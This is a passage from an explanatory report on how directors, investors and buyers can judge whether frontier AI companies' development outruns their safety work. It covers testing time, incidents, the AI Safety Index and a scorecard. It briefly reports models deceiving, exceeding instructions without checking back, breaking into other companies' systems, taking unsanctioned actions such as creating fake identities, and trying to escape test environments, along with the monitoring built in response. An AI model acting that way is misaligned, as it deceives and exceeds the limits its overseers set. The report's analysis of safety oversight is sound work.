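The insurer could then ask its suppliers for the results of outside tests, prompt notice of serious incidents, and a statement of whether they test models they use only internally. The last request matters most for the race between frontier companies, but a purchasing manager would probably drop it first because it does the least for the insurer's own customers.

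One buyer has little power over its AI supplier. Even if the insurer spent its whole $20 million software budget on Claude, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Five hundred such companies would account for about 15% of that revenue, which a supplier would find much harder to ignore. They could adopt the same requirements through an open standards body, which would also reduce the antitrust risk of acting together.

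Suppliers have some reason to cooperate. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to businesses adopting AI, so credible safety checks could help suppliers sell more. But large buyers don't all want the same thing, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

Someone also has to check that suppliers meet the requirements. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that US cybersecurity purchasing rules had struggled to balance trust in suppliers with verification. An insurer buying AI can't inspect a frontier company's training runs, so it could require a report from an independent evaluator and the right to leave the contract if the supplier stops providing one.

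## Judging whether development is outrunning safety work

Directors, investors and customers of a frontier company want to know whether its models are improving faster than its ability to keep them safe. No published number measures this. Several indicators help, but most are easy to misread. A company can also go too fast for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

### What someone would have to measure

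Development outruns safety work when a company's models gain a dangerous ability before the company has safeguards that work against it. For each ability, an observer could record when a model first showed it and when the safeguards passed an outside test. If the safeguards were ready a month early for one ability, two months late for the next, and five months late for a third, the trend would be bad even if there had been no accident. But if the company stopped using the model during those delays, it would be waiting for safety work rather than outrunning it, so the observer also needs to know when the company stopped and resumed using the model.

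Outsiders rarely know when a company first uses a new model, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers use perplexity as a shared measure, alongside other tests, to judge when a model reaches a safety threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

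OpenAI also decided to publish how its perplexity scores have changed, which should help outsiders judge how fast it is progressing. But the scores depend on which text is used in the test, and training a model to carry out long tasks could make it much more dangerous without making it better at predicting text. The proposal also does not set the first threshold.

Safety knowledge has no natural unit. Testing how hard safeguards are to break is more useful than counting research papers, since a method that works on today's models may fail on the next ones. If skilled testers needed 40 hours to get past a filter in spring and only 10 in autumn, the safeguards would be falling behind.

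The hardest part is identifying the cause of any gap between development and safety work, because nobody can observe the same company without rivals. Even without them, it might hurry because it has chips to pay for or because its leaders want cures for diseases sooner. Timing is the best clue. If a company usually gives outside testers four weeks with a model, but only two when a rival has just launched one, competition is a likely reason. One such case proves little, however. Even if testing time were equally likely to rise or fall after each rival launch, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of it falling after four launches in a row.

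### What outsiders can count

Release dates are easy to collect but are a poor measure of how fast AI is developing. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, calls OpenAI's pace "breakneck" after it launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in one month. But companies often sell several versions of one generation, so it is better to count only models that clearly beat the company's previous best.

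A company may also delay a release at a government's request rather than by choice. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*).

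Testing time is more informative, but companies disclose little about it. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), two companies said the longest continuous access any outside tester had before release was more than two weeks. The next option, which neither chose, was more than three. OpenAI said outside tests finished only after many of its own teams were using the model. Google DeepMind said it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests, but the summary published with the model didn't mention those changes. Calendar time can also mislead, because ten testers may learn more in two weeks than one does in six.

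The same survey asked how many technical staff work mainly on safety research. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. Even an exact number would be ambiguous, because someone who trains a model to follow instructions improves both its safety and its sales.

Figures for safety compute are just as scarce. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the models it monitors. If running those models took a tenth of OpenAI's total compute, monitoring would take 2% of the total. The estimate doesn't cover research into new safety methods, so it can't show whether OpenAI devotes enough compute to safety.

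A long delay between building a model and releasing it is a good sign if the company spends the time on testing, and a bad sign if it uses the model to build a stronger one. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what the company allowed the model to do during that time. OpenAI decided on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities and launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, so the delay was at least three and a half weeks.

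Incidents show that safeguards have failed, but the number detected depends on how closely people monitor the models. Suppose a company has ten serious incidents in one quarter and detects five. The next quarter, after improving its monitoring, it has nine and detects eight. Reported incidents rise from five to eight even though the models behaved slightly better.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyberattack tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the models fairly would also require knowing how long each one ran and what it could access.

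### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, published its latest index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and sent each company 35 questions, and five replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

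| Company | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Preparation for superhuman AI | Overall grade in December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D |
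| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The fourth column comes from the institute's Existential Safety area, which covers plans, research and controls for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The industry was weakest in this area. Overall, four companies' grades fell, and only Meta's rose.

The grades are useful for comparing companies, but they have weaknesses. The institute can't verify what companies report, and it admits it can't always tell poor safety from poor disclosure. All six areas count equally, so raising a D to a B in information sharing adds as much to the overall score as the same improvement in preparing for superhuman AI. The institute also gives companies credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a call it organised in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company that sincerely rejects such a ban loses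 credit over a policy disagreement.

Small changes between editions may mean little, since the institute added two indicators and one expert. Evidence collection ended on 3 June, before OpenAI's summer slowdown and before outside evaluators arrived at Anthropic. Most importantly for judging the race, competition isn't necessarily the cause of a low grade, since Mistral came last though its models weren't the most capable.

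Two newer trackers assess models rather than companies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes another, which found large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Both can be more up to date than a twice-yearly index. But a model that refuses requests for weapons advice could still be dangerous when working unsupervised inside the company that made it.

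### Signs that pressure is winning

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall and found that it matched two of Anthropic's models at coding for about half the cost per task. The pace and pricing are strong evidence of commercial competition but weaker evidence of neglected safety, because some of the competition was over price and Google may have tested the four models at the same time. The rapid releases would be more worrying if Google had given testers less time with each model.

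Anthropic has been more direct about the incentive. As Mowshowitz reads its prospectus, the company tells investors that it must automate AI research or lose to its rivals. A prospectus has to list ways the business could fail, so Anthropic may be overstating the danger, but it has still told investors that it can't easily slow down.

Companies have also cited rivals when they weakened their promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause pledge. The index's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges. This is probably the best evidence that competition affects safety decisions, because the companies themselves give it as a reason. But none of them had reached the point where the old promise would have forced a long stop, so it shows only what they are willing to do.

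Staff departures are harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names four people who recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, but doesn't give their reasons. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) links the company's more cautious mood in September to resignations and to warnings from former researchers. People also leave for better jobs or because they are tired, so a resignation is evidence about pace only when the person gives pace as a reason. Several departures from the same safety team in one quarter would still be a good reason for a director to ask questions.

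### Signs of restraint

In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The company acted after its models broke into other companies' systems during testing and its Astra model showed signs of dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this was the first time a frontier company had slowed work on one of its own models because of cyberattack risks.

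OpenAI wrote that its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The company also had practical reasons to act. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits or new restrictions, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI did show restraint, but only briefly, as GPT-6 Astra came out within five weeks of the company announcing the delay.

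The clearest example came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Gangwar writes that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help, so OpenAI presumably gave up some sales and part of its lead.

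But OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to hold the model back. Businesses don't want an agent that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI was also short of compute, and earlier that month had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because so many people were using Astra. The news came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), so the timing may have helped politically. However, OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal reported it, which makes publicity a somewhat less likely motive.

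A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Customers therefore waited at most two months longer than planned. A short delay isn't necessarily a failure, since the aim is to fix the problem. OpenAI could make a much stronger case that it fixed it by publishing the results of the same deception tests on both models. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

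OpenAI's decision to put off its share sale is weaker evidence. In August, Axios described both OpenAI and Anthropic as preparing to list, but only Anthropic has done so. Waiting may protect OpenAI from impatient public shareholders for a while, and it delays access to a large source of money. But OpenAI's costs in 2025 were more than twice its revenue, so it has an obvious financial reason to wait until its accounts improve. It can also keep developing models with private money, so a later listing doesn't by itself slow development.

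Anthropic has mostly added safeguards instead of delaying models. It told Fortune (2026) that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. It has also built a system to stop any model that seems to be trying to escape its test environment. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, the transfer costs $150 million a year, or about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic also loses whatever those engineers would have built. Security also protects trade secrets and reassures customers, so Anthropic had other reasons to do much of this.

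Anthropic has also let evaluators work inside the company, but none of these steps has visibly slowed its releases. Claude Fable 5.2 was available by November, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

### Does good practice spread?

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety through a "race to the top", in which rivals copy practices that attract staff and customers. His evidence is mostly his own experience with recruits, so it helps to check which practices have spread.

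Published safety frameworks are the best example of a safety practice spreading among companies, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted them before any law required it. Their later spread is weaker evidence because some laws now require them. OpenAI and Anthropic had also built similar automatic monitoring systems by September 2026, but both had just had incidents. They may have been reacting to those incidents, without staff or customers rewarding either company for the monitoring.

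Some practices haven't spread. The index's reviewers still called Anthropic the industry leader in publishing both the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how they should behave. They urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before giving many employees access. Pledges to pause were spreading at first but later weakened at four companies. When OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic didn't follow, arguing in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but its decision suggests that practices that slow a company down spread less easily than documents and monitoring tools.

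Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws other companies into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers Anthropic's best practices still badly inadequate. He also worries that job candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits value.

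Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, so the disagreement is about how much this raises the risk and how much Anthropic's example lowers it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without Anthropic. If its example cut that by a fifth, to 16%, and the extra competition then raised it by a quarter, the chance would be back at 20%. Nobody has measured either effect. Mowshowitz's strongest point is that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks it works less well. A company that believed in the race to the top could therefore give up some of its lead and still keep much of its influence.

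### A quarterly scorecard

A director can demand most of the figures below, while investors and journalists will have to collect what they can from publications, evaluators and staff.

| What to check | Result that supports the claim that competition drives the pace | Result that counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside testing time before release | It gets shorter after a rival launches a strong model | It stays the same or gets longer |
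| Safety's share of technical staff and compute | It falls in quarters when the company loses ground | It holds steady or rises in those quarters |
| Internal use of new models | The company lets many staff use them before outside tests finish, and cites rivals | Outside tests come first, even when the company is behind |
| Serious incidents per million hours of AI work | The rate rises and the company carries on to keep up | The rate rises and the company stops until it has fixed the cause |
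| Delayed or cancelled models | A rival's launch ends the delay before the model passes the failed test | The delay ends only when an outsider confirms that the model has passed |
| Safety promises | The company weakens one because a rival won't match it | The company keeps one that costs it customers |

If safeguards fall further behind but none of the changes follow rivals' moves, development is outrunning safety work for some reason other than competition, and an agreement between competitors may not fix it. The first row deserves the most weight because dates are hard to reinterpret afterwards. A missing figure should be left blank rather than counted as a bad result, but if a company stops publishing a figure just after falling behind, it is reasonable to ask why.

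Before seeing the new figures, anyone using the scorecard should write down what change would matter, such as a 25% cut in testing time. One bad quarter could be chance, so it makes sense to compare each company with its own past over at least a year. But a director shouldn't wait a year to act on incidents or dangerous test results.
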